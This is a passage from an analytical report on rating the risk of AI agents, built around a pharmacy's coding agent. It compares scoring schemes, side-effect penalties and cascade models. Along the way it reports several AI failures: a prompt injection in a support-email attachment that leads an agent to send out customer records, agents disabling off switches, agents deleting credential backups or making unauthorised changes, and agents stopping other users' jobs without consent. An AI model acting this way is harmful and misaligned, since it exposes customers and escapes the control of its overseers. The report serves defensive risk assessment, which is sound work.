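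| Both | Damaged code or stalled builds, which engineers can repair from their own copies | Low |

The release check lowers the rating for email even though the token still works, because without the customer database the agent no longer has a list of 200,000 addresses. An assessor who rated the mail system on its own would miss this, since the harm an agent can do through one system may depend on what it can get from another.

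The bottom two rows apply when the assessor assumes that the agent's errors are unintentional. If the assessor instead assumes that the agent pursues harmful goals, the tier should stay high, because the agent may disguise its code to get past the engineer.

### TrustX ARC

The Responsible AI Institute's researchers built ARC around twelve dimensions, and an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each:

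| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems, or several domains |
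| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated data or the company's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it |
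| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes |

An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if any of its scores is 3 or if it is at the highest of five autonomy levels, where the user can only watch. Otherwise, it goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and into Tier 1 if every score is 1.

In effect, ARC assigns a tier based on the highest of an agent's twelve ratings. According to the paper, averaging the ratings separates low from medium risk, but the average never changes the tier. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one rating is 2 or higher, and then the agent is already in Tier 2 or 3.

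The researchers want such a rule because, they argue, no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their example is a decision support system that only advises people. Its scores average 1.42, which looks low, but it goes into Tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

That argument is persuasive for dimensions that measure consequences, such as blast radius, but several of ARC's dimensions measure something else. An unwatched agent with only a calculator would score 3 for autonomy and go into the highest tier. A writing assistant that remembers its user's font preference for a year would also go into the highest tier, even if it had no other risky feature. Autonomy and memory can make a failure more likely or harder to notice, but they should not determine the tier of an agent that cannot damage anything important.

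The paper's examples also show how much the tier depends on the scorer. The rubric gives 3 for authority to carry out full transactions, which would put an agent that handles purchases, payments and claims in Tier 3. But the researchers scored this agent 1 for action authority and 1 for reversibility, and it ended up in Tier 2. They also expected a tool that only suggests code to be in Tier 1, but their scores put it in Tier 2 because it may see confidential code and keeps some memory during a session. The researchers acknowledge that assessors may interpret the rubric differently.

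Under ARC's guidance on coding agents, the same agent's tier depends on whether the assessor traces what it can reach. The researchers expect Tier 2 for an agent that edits files with approval and Tier 3 for one with access to production. The pharmacy's agent has no direct access to production, so an assessor who read only its permissions might choose Tier 2. An assessor who followed its path to production through the build service would score it 3 for blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity.

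### Stanford's risk levels

*Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guidance for its staff, uses descriptions instead of scores. An agent's level depends on the data it handles, the actions it can take, its influence on decisions, and its autonomy and exposure to outsiders.

An agent is low-risk if it gives information to people inside the university, is read-only, or has easily reversible effects. A moderate-risk agent analyses internal data, informs decisions, or makes limited use of tools within a fixed workflow. An agent is high-risk if it can use tools to affect sensitive data, work across the university's main systems without human oversight, or do things that are hard to undo. Each description covers systems with "any of" its features, so an agent can fit several levels, and the sensible reading is that the highest one applies.

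Stanford keeps location as a separate label. An individual agent works for one person using that person's credentials, and its main risk is that sensitive data leaks. An internal workflow agent often has elevated privileges, and its main risk is "privileged action at scale". An external-facing agent deals with applicants, patients or the public, and its main risks are legal and reputational. Each category has its own safeguards, such as narrow credentials for internal agents and mandatory disclosure for external ones.

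This is a better use of location than ranking internal agents below external ones. The pharmacy's agent would be a high-risk internal workflow agent, so it would need strict supervision and narrow credentials but not the content filters meant for public chatbots.

The levels are less suitable for agents that could harm people or organizations outside the university. Stanford's examples are in scope only if they involve the university's administrative data, high-risk data or health information. This limit makes sense for an institution protecting its own records, but it could exclude an agent with open internet access and no sensitive data, like those that broke into companies during hacking tests in 2026.

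### MATRA

Van hamme and colleagues begin with the harm and work backwards to its causes. The assessor lists the system's assets, such as databases, credentials and messaging accounts. People who know the business then say how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The answers become a list of specific harms, such as "customer records stolen from the production database".

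For each harm, the assessor draws an attack tree, a diagram of everything that must happen for the harm to occur. For example, to steal customer records, someone must manipulate the agent, and the agent must send the data out. Under each requirement, the assessor lists the possible methods and rates how likely each is to succeed. Each requirement gets the likelihood of its easiest method, since an attacker will choose that one. The harm occurs only if every requirement is met, so it gets the likelihood of the least likely one. The assessor then uses a table to combine likelihood and impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

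The researchers applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They modelled a developer who runs a booking website alone and lets the agent use a shell, a browser, a messaging account, the production database and the customer support inbox. They found nine harms and rated eight high in impact. They rated the ninth, corruption of the agent's long-term memory, moderate.

In one scenario, a customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent follows them, looks up other customers' records and sends the records out. With the default settings, this scored 9, or very high. A sandbox without network access blocked commands that send data from the shell, but the score stayed at 9 because the agent's messaging tool ran outside the sandbox and could still email the records. The agent could also leak them by putting them in the address of an image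 in a chat message, which the chat program would fetch automatically. The score fell to 3, or moderate, only with a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on the agent's messages.

In another scenario, which involves no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the "unpaid" condition. It cancels every old booking, customers get false notices, and the payment system tries to refund them. This scenario scored 6, which is rated high. Giving the agent a read-only database account cut the score to 3.

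That score of 6 combines assumptions about an accident and an attack. The people rating the assets judged corruption of the database high in impact if an attacker caused it and moderate if it happened by accident. The method gives each harm its highest rating from any cause, so the accident also received a high rating. A moderate rating would have produced a score of 4 in the table. Separate rows for accidents and attacks would avoid this.

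In every scenario the researchers rescored, safeguards lowered the likelihood rating but left the impact rating high. This understates the benefit of the read-only database account, because an agent that can only read bookings cannot cancel them. But the developer's workspace also contained a file of production database credentials. If any of those credentials allow changes, the read-only account protects against honest mistakes but not against an agent that looks for an account with more permissions.

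MATRA is better than a general questionnaire at finding the safeguard that matters. An ARC score of 3 for data egress would not have shown that the messaging tool ran outside the sandbox. But someone has to draw a tree for every serious harm, and they can miss ways of causing it. The likelihoods are also expert judgements, because the researchers analysed the system on paper instead of attacking it.

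### A formula for banks

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for agents at financial institutions, as part of a system that also models how one agent's failure spreads to others. An agent's score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, one whose recommendations a person acts on gets 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without confirmation gets 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total score for the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible ones.

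The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. The numbering is the reverse of ARC's, so Tier 1 is the highest.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent has eight tools for its three systems. Three make reversible changes (editing files, merging code and starting builds) and five only read, so T is 3 × 2.5 + 5 × 0.5, or 10. Engineers hear only about exceptions, so A is 4. The result then depends on how the assessor judges impact:

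| How the assessor judges impact | I | Calculation | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the job description, "helps engineers write code" | 3 | 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 | 11.2 | 3 (lowest) |
| From what the agent can reach | 8 | 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 10 | 23.2 | 2 |
| Maximum impact | 10 | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 | 28.0 | 2 |

Rating the agent by what it can reach more than doubles its score and moves it up a tier. The formula can't correct a bad estimate of impact, because T counts only the tools the agent officially has, not the customer database and payment account it reaches through other programs.

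The last row shows a problem with multiplying impact by autonomy, since the agent has the worst impact on the scale but falls just short of the highest tier. At an autonomy level of 3, where a person reviews logs daily, an agent with maximum impact can score at most 0.6 × 30 + 8 = 26, whatever its tools. If a person approves every action, it can score at most 14, which is in the lowest tier. That combination may be rare, because the benchmark for an impact of 10 describes an action that nobody confirms, but the same limit would apply to any other catastrophe that an assessor rates 10. The formula thus lets human supervision offset a catastrophic consequence, even though a daily log review happens after the agent has acted.

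The agent's tier also depends on small judgements. If the assessor decides that starting a build is irreversible, T rises to 12.5, and an agent with maximum impact scores 29 and moves into Tier 1.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with common risk ratings, including arithmetic on rankings. An impact of 8 is worse than an impact of 4, but multiplying by these scores assumes it is twice as bad, which nobody has shown. The score tables used by Van hamme and colleagues have a related weakness, because they give a frequent nuisance and an unlikely disaster the same score of 3. Krisper recommends replacing rankings with real quantities, but for agents many of those are guesses.

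Adding scores together can hide a severe risk. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. It adds five weighted scores and scales the total to a maximum of 10. A skill with the worst marks for both irreversibility and blast radius, and zero for the other three, gets (1.5 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 2.7, or 3.9, and is classified as "benign". That may be fair in a search for malicious skills, since a dangerous skill isn't necessarily malicious, but it would be the wrong way to decide how carefully to supervise an agent.

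### The case for scoring

The main argument for scores is that the highest-rating rule puts too many agents in the highest tier. Four of the seven agent types that ARC's researchers scored were in the highest tier, and none was in the lowest. If most of a company's agents need outside validation, the company may do it badly for all of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula spreads 17 invented agents much more evenly, with four in the highest tier, six in the middle and seven in the lowest.

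Designers can choose their numbers to spread agents evenly across tiers, so an even spread isn't evidence that the tiers are right. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, multiplies an agent's risk by factors for reversibility, transparency and effect on patients. It describes the values as illustrative and says they were chosen to spread agents across the risk categories.

Scores also reward partial improvements. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) multiplies criticality, autonomy, permission and impact. Its examples range from 1 for a simple writing aid to 48 for an agent that can change access policies in production. The industry group notes that a small improvement in one factor can noticeably lower the total. Under the highest-rating rule, a company that fixes eleven of twelve serious problems stays in the same tier, so it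 has less reason to fix the eleven. But multiplying also lets an operator lower a score by adding approvals while leaving the worst consequence in place.

Scoring errors are another reason not to rely on the highest of many ratings. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve of ARC's dimensions, and an assessor wrongly gives a 3 once in every 20 scores. The chance of at least one wrong 3, which would put the agent in the top tier, is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The same errors would barely change an average. Rating a few specific effects, as in the pharmacy's table, leaves fewer chances for such errors than rating a dozen general properties.

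A company can get most of the benefit of both methods by basing each agent's tier on its highest consequence rating and using a score to rank agents within the tier. Every agent with a catastrophic consequence then gets the full set of duties, and reviewers use the score to decide which ones to look at first.

### Whether assessors agree

Two assessors should put the same agent in the same tier, but there is little evidence that they would, and it is indirect. Huang and colleagues had two people rate the strength of security safeguards on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of 30 items and were within one level for 96.7%. They disagreed mainly about safeguards that the documentation described but that left no evidence to inspect. On a three-tier scale, a one-level difference can determine whether an agent gets outside validation or a checklist.

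Reversibility is hard to judge. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorted agents' tools into five classes, with higher classes for tools whose actions are harder to undo. One of the researchers then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, keeping the draft class for 75, moving 67 to a higher class and six to a lower one, and leaving two unrated. The number in the highest class grew from 34 to 65. The paper doesn't present this result as agreement between independent people, because the reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI model had proposed. Still, the result suggests that a quick first classification can badly underestimate how many actions are hard to undo.

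People agree more when they judge single actions. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people independently judged whether each of 84 agent actions was safe. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is fairly good, but they were judging actions in front of them, while an assessor has to imagine every action an agent could take.

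Assessors are likely to disagree more when they see different evidence. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate how well developers had engineered 30 agents. The ratings measure quality rather than consequences, but they also place each agent at a level. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the models saw different evidence, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. If the same is true of risk tiers, agreeing on the list of what an agent can reach would improve consistency more than refining the scale.

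Consistent rating is also an unsolved problem in older fields. Security teams have long used a standard score for the severity of software flaws, but *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports that different evaluators are still likely to score the same flaw differently. The evaluators in its survey took about five minutes per assessment.

### Whether tiers predict harm

None of the four schemes comes with evidence that agents in higher tiers do more harm. ARC's scores are illustrations of typical agents, Stanford's levels are a policy, MATRA's case study is a model of one system, and Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system in a simulation.

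The scheme could be tested by looking only at agents that failed and comparing the damage each caused with its rating before the failure. This would be fairer than counting incidents per tier, because if the scheme works, agents in the highest tier have the strongest safeguards and may fail less often than the others. Companies would have to record the ratings in advance, since a rating assigned after a failure could be chosen to fit the damage. Serious failures are rare enough that one company would need many years of records, so companies would probably have to pool theirs.

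Until someone does this, a tier is best treated as a decision about how much care an agent needs. The pharmacy can defend its high tier by pointing to 200,000 customer records and a path to them, and anyone who disagrees can check that path.

### What a tier triggers

Three of the schemes spell out the duties that come with each tier:

| Scheme | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
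| ARC | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |
| Stanford | A checklist and user awareness | Regular monitoring, accuracy tests, a way to reach a human | Human oversight, a data risk assessment, annual review, a tested kill switch |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Checks on the overall pattern of outputs, 50 recorded samples of reasoning | 200 samples | Tests against planted instructions and of every tool's limits, 500 samples |

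Some of these duties limit what an agent can do, while others only help people see what it has done. An audit log would help the pharmacy find out which records its agent had disclosed, but the customers' medical details would still be public. When effects are irreversible, preventive duties such as approvals and narrower credentials deserve priority over logs and reviews.

The separate ratings are a better guide to safeguards than the tier. A kill switch would help against false refunds, which add up over days, but it would be nearly useless for stopping the agent from copying the database, which takes only minutes. The pharmacy should therefore start with the release check and the forgotten token.

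Once both safeguards are working, the agent's rating may fall to low. Its duties should still be based on the high rating it had before the safeguards, just as a dam's class doesn't depend on how strong the dam is.

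## Side effects and cascades that the estimate misses

The pharmacy's agent is in the high tier because an assessor traced seven systems and rated four harmful effects, but even an assessment this careful can miss harm. The agent may change a listed system in a way nobody thought of, or a failure may spread to systems and people outside the list. Many agents may also together cause harm that none would cause alone.

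### Changes the task did not call for

A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. For example, an Australian gym-booking assistant removed another customer from a waiting list when its user only wanted a place in a class. ASD (2026) connects the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets its goal but conflicts with what the user meant.

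An assessor who traced the assistant's connections would have found the booking system at once. But a booking system allows many kinds of change, and an assessor rates only the ones they think of. Suppose, similarly, that an engineer asks the pharmacy's agent to speed up the checkout page, and the agent removes a slow check for dangerous drug combinations. The production service it changed is on the pharmacy's list, but none of the four rated effects describes this change.

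Researchers have tried to get around this by measuring side effects in general, without listing them in advance.

### Relative reachability

Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer rewards the agent for its task and subtracts a penalty for disturbing anything else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

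task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

A state is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. The baseline is the state the designer compares the current state with, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets how much that difference reduces the agent's reward. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but an agent making an omelette will still break the eggs, because it gets no reward otherwise.

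A simple choice for d is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But any irreversible change then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can ever reach s from x and 0 otherwise. Other versions give a lower value to states that take longer to reach.

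Suppose an agent has to clear two records from a screen. Each record can be active, archived or destroyed, which makes nine possible states. The agent can restore a record it has archived, but not one it has destroyed. The baseline is the starting state, in which both records are active.

| What the agent does | States it can still reach | Penalty for not being able to return | Relative reachability penalty |
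|---|---|---|---|
| Archives both records | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys one, archives the other | 3 of 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Destroys both | 1 of 9 | 1 | 0.89 |

If clearing the screen earns a reward of 1 and β is 1, the agent keeps the full reward by archiving both records but only 0.11 by destroying them. It learns to archive them, although nobody told it that destroying records is bad.

### Attainable utility preservation

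Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took the action now and pursued that goal from then on. The agent's reward for an action becomes

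task reward − λ × penalty ÷ Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Here λ sets the price, as β does above, and the division stops the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals.

Suppose one extra goal needs the two records and another needs free disk space. If the agent does nothing, it could earn 10 on each. If it destroys the records, it could earn 0 on the first and 12 on the second. The penalty adds the sizes of the two changes, 10 + 2 = 12, and dividing by 20, the total for doing nothing, gives 0.6. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, destroying the records lowers the agent's reward of 1 by 0.4.

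The penalty counts the gain of 2 as well as the loss of 10. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues observed this when they tested agents that could disable an off switch. With one choice of baseline, the agents disabled it when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty also counted gains. However, penalising gains can also discourage useful improvements.

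The extra goals can be random. In *Conservative Agency*, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues explain that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that breaks a machine interferes with every goal that needs it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), one random goal was enough in SafeLife, a set of larger test worlds based on the Game of Life, which simulates growing patterns of cells.

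### What to compare with

Both methods depend on the choice of baseline, and an unsuitable one can create new bad behaviour. The gym assistant shows how:

| Baseline | The comparison | What can go wrong | At the gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | The agent prevents other people's changes | It stops other customers from booking |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work after collecting the reward | It books the class, then cancels it |
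| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty can miss delayed effects | It sets up a rule that removes a customer the next day |

Krakovna and colleagues saw the first two problems in gridworlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, agents under either of the newer penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. With the inaction baseline and some versions of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break.

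Stepwise inaction avoided both problems, but the designer has to simulate what happens after each action to catch delayed effects. The simplest version of attainable utility preservation looks only one step ahead. It failed to stop an agent from disabling its off switch, because the agent could have disabled it one step later anyway. In a worked example by Turner and colleagues, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. At the paper's usual settings, it would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with being switched off.

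Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against that baseline doesn't discourage it from spilling coffee in the car.

Anyone who relies on backups also has to decide whether to compare the recovered data with the saved copy or with what would exist now if the agent had not acted. *Can You Undo It?* tested ways of recovering text files after an agent had edited them. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased whatever a colleague had written since. A merge kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. If the pharmacy restored last night's customer database, it would likewise lose today's orders.

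The same paper sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The gym assistant could not put the customer back on the waiting list, so it did not meet the second condition.

### Why the measures stay in small worlds

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every possible state with every other. Twenty records with three possible states each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and the pharmacy has 200,000 customers. Krakovna and colleagues concede that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the larger test worlds, concludes that both methods need more research before anyone can use them in large, changing environments.

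More computing power would not solve the whole problem. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that the measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, and an agent in the open world sees only a small part of it. The basic form of relative reachability also gives every state equal weight, so losing a patient's allergy note could count no more than losing a draft memo. Designers could learn weights from people's judgements, but then they would again have to find out what people care about.

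Both methods add a penalty to the reward from which an agent learns. A company that buys access to a finished language model usually cannot add such a penalty, but an assessor can still apply the idea behind both methods by asking what people can no longer do after an action that they could have done without it.

### Tests on language-model agents

Designers of tests for language-model agents avoid measuring the whole environment by deciding in advance which changes the user has authorised and counting any other change as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used this method to test 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two of her emails fit that description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so forwarding either without asking counts as unauthorised.

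Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An operator who checked only whether the work was finished would have missed the changes in those successful runs. Ambiguous requests were the biggest source, but even with those requests excluded, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate was about twice as high for linked records, such as a recurring series of meetings, as for standalone ones.

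GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorised change was 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2's was 23.9%. A model's success rate is therefore a poor guide to its side effects. Newer models may do better, and the test did not measure how much harm the changes would do.

Coding agents can do more damage because they have more powerful tools. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files and a backup with the only copy of the company's production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup.

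How often the agents overstepped depended heavily on the prompt and on the software around the model. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of them when the prompt left this out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% in a product that asks before continuing to 27.7% in a more permissive one. A company that tests an agent with carefully worded limits may therefore see far fewer side effects than its engineers will with everyday requests.

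In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes agents that treated a request for an explanation as permission to change the code.

An agent may also foresee a side effect and accept it. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows agents an animal in their path and what they would lose by avoiding it, then records whether they avoid it. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so an agent that avoids one kind of harm may be careless about another.

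These side effects do not enlarge the reachable set, because the agent can already affect everything it changes. An assessor can allow for them by rating the worst change the agent could make to each system, whether or not its task gives it a reason to make that change. For the pharmacy, that means adding a row for unsafe changes to the website itself. The tier would stay high, but the pharmacy would learn that it needs to test the medicine check after every release.

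### Failures that spread through dependencies

A cascade is harm that spreads because one affected system disturbs the next. The graph of what an agent can reach should include every such link, but assessors draw it mainly from permissions and network routes, and many dependencies appear in neither. If a pharmacy's website fails, its patients may all ring a nearby pharmacy and overwhelm the staff there, although the two businesses share no computer system.

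A software outage in 2024 shows how far such harm can spread, though no AI agent caused it. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed many of its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

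If an agent had permission to publish such updates, an assessor could use the company's customer list to identify the computers at risk. It would be much harder to identify the passengers and patients at risk, because the effect on them depends on what each customer uses its computers for and whether its staff can work without them.

Narayanan and Nagaraj model part of this problem for a bank that runs many agents. In their graph, an arrow runs from each agent to any agent that uses its output. Each agent must pass a behavioural test before it can run. If one fails, the system also blocks every agent that depends on its output, directly or through other agents.

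The blocked agents are exactly those downstream of a failure. Every blocked agent has a failed or blocked agent upstream. If that agent is blocked too, the same is true of it, and so on. The graph is finite and has no loops, so this chain must end, and it can end only at an agent that failed.

A separate score shows how seriously the failure affects each agent. It starts with the agent's own risk score and adds 15 for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one.

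The researchers tried this in a simulation with 17 invented agents and 15 links. When they made the agent that manages trades fail, the system blocked six others and left ten running. One of the blocked agents warns staff when trades break the bank's limits. Its score rose from 16.4 to 36.4 because one agent upstream had failed and another was blocked.

The proof already guaranteed which agents the system would block, so the simulation confirms only that the program follows the rule. It provides no evidence about how failures spread in a real bank. The rule also assumes that a failure always passes to every dependent agent, even one that checks its inputs. This is cautious about bad data, but blocking an agent can also do harm. While the warning agent is blocked, the bank could break its trading limits without anyone noticing, unless a person takes over its job.

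The model also covers only the links that developers declare. In the simulation, the four agents in the highest tier don't depend on any other agent, so a failure in one cannot spread to the others. But if all four used the same language model, a faulty new version could affect them together. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend every agent whose language model changes until the agent passes its tests again. A bank that runs all its agents on one language model would therefore have to suspend them all whenever that model changed.

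When agents work in a loop, for example when one reviews another's work and sends it back, the researchers treat each round as a new set of nodes and fix a maximum number of rounds. Seventeen agents and ten rounds would make 170 nodes. The method works only if software stops the loop at the limit.

An assessor can do the same by adding dependencies to the graph and repeating the search. The pharmacy might add the courier that reads its delivery addresses and the clinics that send it prescriptions. Each of those has others that depend on it, so the search could continue well past anything the pharmacy knows about.

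### Harm that takes many agents

A cascade starts with a failure, but harm can also arise when every agent is doing a reasonable job for its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this with 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where users compete for something scarce. It compared a team, in which each user has a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

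They used five models, though not all of them in every setting, and usually ran each scenario 20 times. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams that could exchange messages:

| Setting | What the users share | Measure of success | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
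| Software release | One or two test machines before a deadline | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the team's rate |

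The causes differed between settings. In research computing, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it often ordered before the message entered its context.

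Messages did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without them and 69.5% with them in the runs that allow a direct comparison. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the score of teams that could exchange messages to 95.3%, better than the coordinator's. The results show that a group can do badly at work its agents are able to do well, but not how often this happens in real clinics, because Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict.

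Classifying the clinic's agents one at a time would miss this, because each agent can move a routine appointment and book its own patient, and its rating is the same whether the clinic deals with one such agent or fifty. The coordinator acts for every patient, so it could be rated higher than any agent in the team, even though more of its patients were booked in time than the team's.

Agents can make sensible choices, break no rules and still produce a bad result together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each choose between two services. Service A can finish six jobs and service B two, so the group could finish eight. If all nine see evidence that A is working and choose it, they finish six jobs and leave B idle. If each instead chose A at random with a probability of 81%, they would finish 7.29 jobs on average.

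Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. Overload fell almost to zero when resources were abundant. An agent's contribution to overload can therefore change when other agents arrive or capacity falls, even if its own permissions stay the same.

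Assessing all the agents as one unit would help if one organisation ran them, but patients who bring their own agents can't assess everyone else's. The clinic is best placed to see the total load on its calendar and to limit it.

### What an assessor can do about it

No method can determine access exactly in every system, and cascades and groups of agents add uncertainty. An assessor can choose where to stop counting effects, allow for those the estimate misses, limit the agent, or assume the worst.

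The option that takes the least work is to follow dependencies for a fixed number of steps and report that number with the result. In the bank simulation, an assessor who stopped one step from the failed agent would find two of the six blocked agents. An assessor who went two steps would find five, and one who went three would find all six. A fixed cut-off makes assessments easier to compare, but it doesn't limit how much harm could occur past that point. Readers can judge that harm better if the assessor names the first systems left out.

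Assessors can add a margin to the estimate to allow for connections that nobody found. For example, they might raise the rating by one level if an agent can write code or use the internet. This leads to extra supervision for agents that may not need it, and nobody has the data to determine how large the margin should be. Adding 20% to a list of OpenAI's own systems would not have covered the July 2026 incident, in which agents went from OpenAI's package service into another company's production systems.

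Caps on spending and speed limit the damage an agent can do, as long as the agent cannot change them. With a cap of 1,000 messages a day, the pharmacy's mail system would need 200 days instead of 33 minutes to email every customer, which gives staff more time to notice a mistake. But the pharmacy could no longer warn every customer about a recalled medicine on the same day, unless a person could lift the cap. Caps also don't prevent harm that takes only one action, such as entering a wrong dose in one patient's record. Agents with different owners can each stay under their own caps and still overload a shared system, so whoever runs that system needs a cap on the total.

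Osogami proposes capping the number of actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100. Actions are much easier to count than effects on the world. But Osogami assumes that developers can identify and remove dangerous actions, so that each remaining action is harmless by itself. A single shell command can erase a disk, so for an agent with a shell, the cap does little to limit the worst harm.

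Delays before irreversible steps give people time to cancel them. The pharmacy could hold each software release for a day while staff test it, but an urgent fix would have to wait too. A delay also fails to limit harm if nobody checks the step during the wait, or if the assessor has wrongly classed the step as reversible.

Asking a person to approve such steps has a similar drawback. *Can You Undo It?* applied its approval rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs. The rules, which treat unknown tools as irreversible by default, would have interrupted the agents 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

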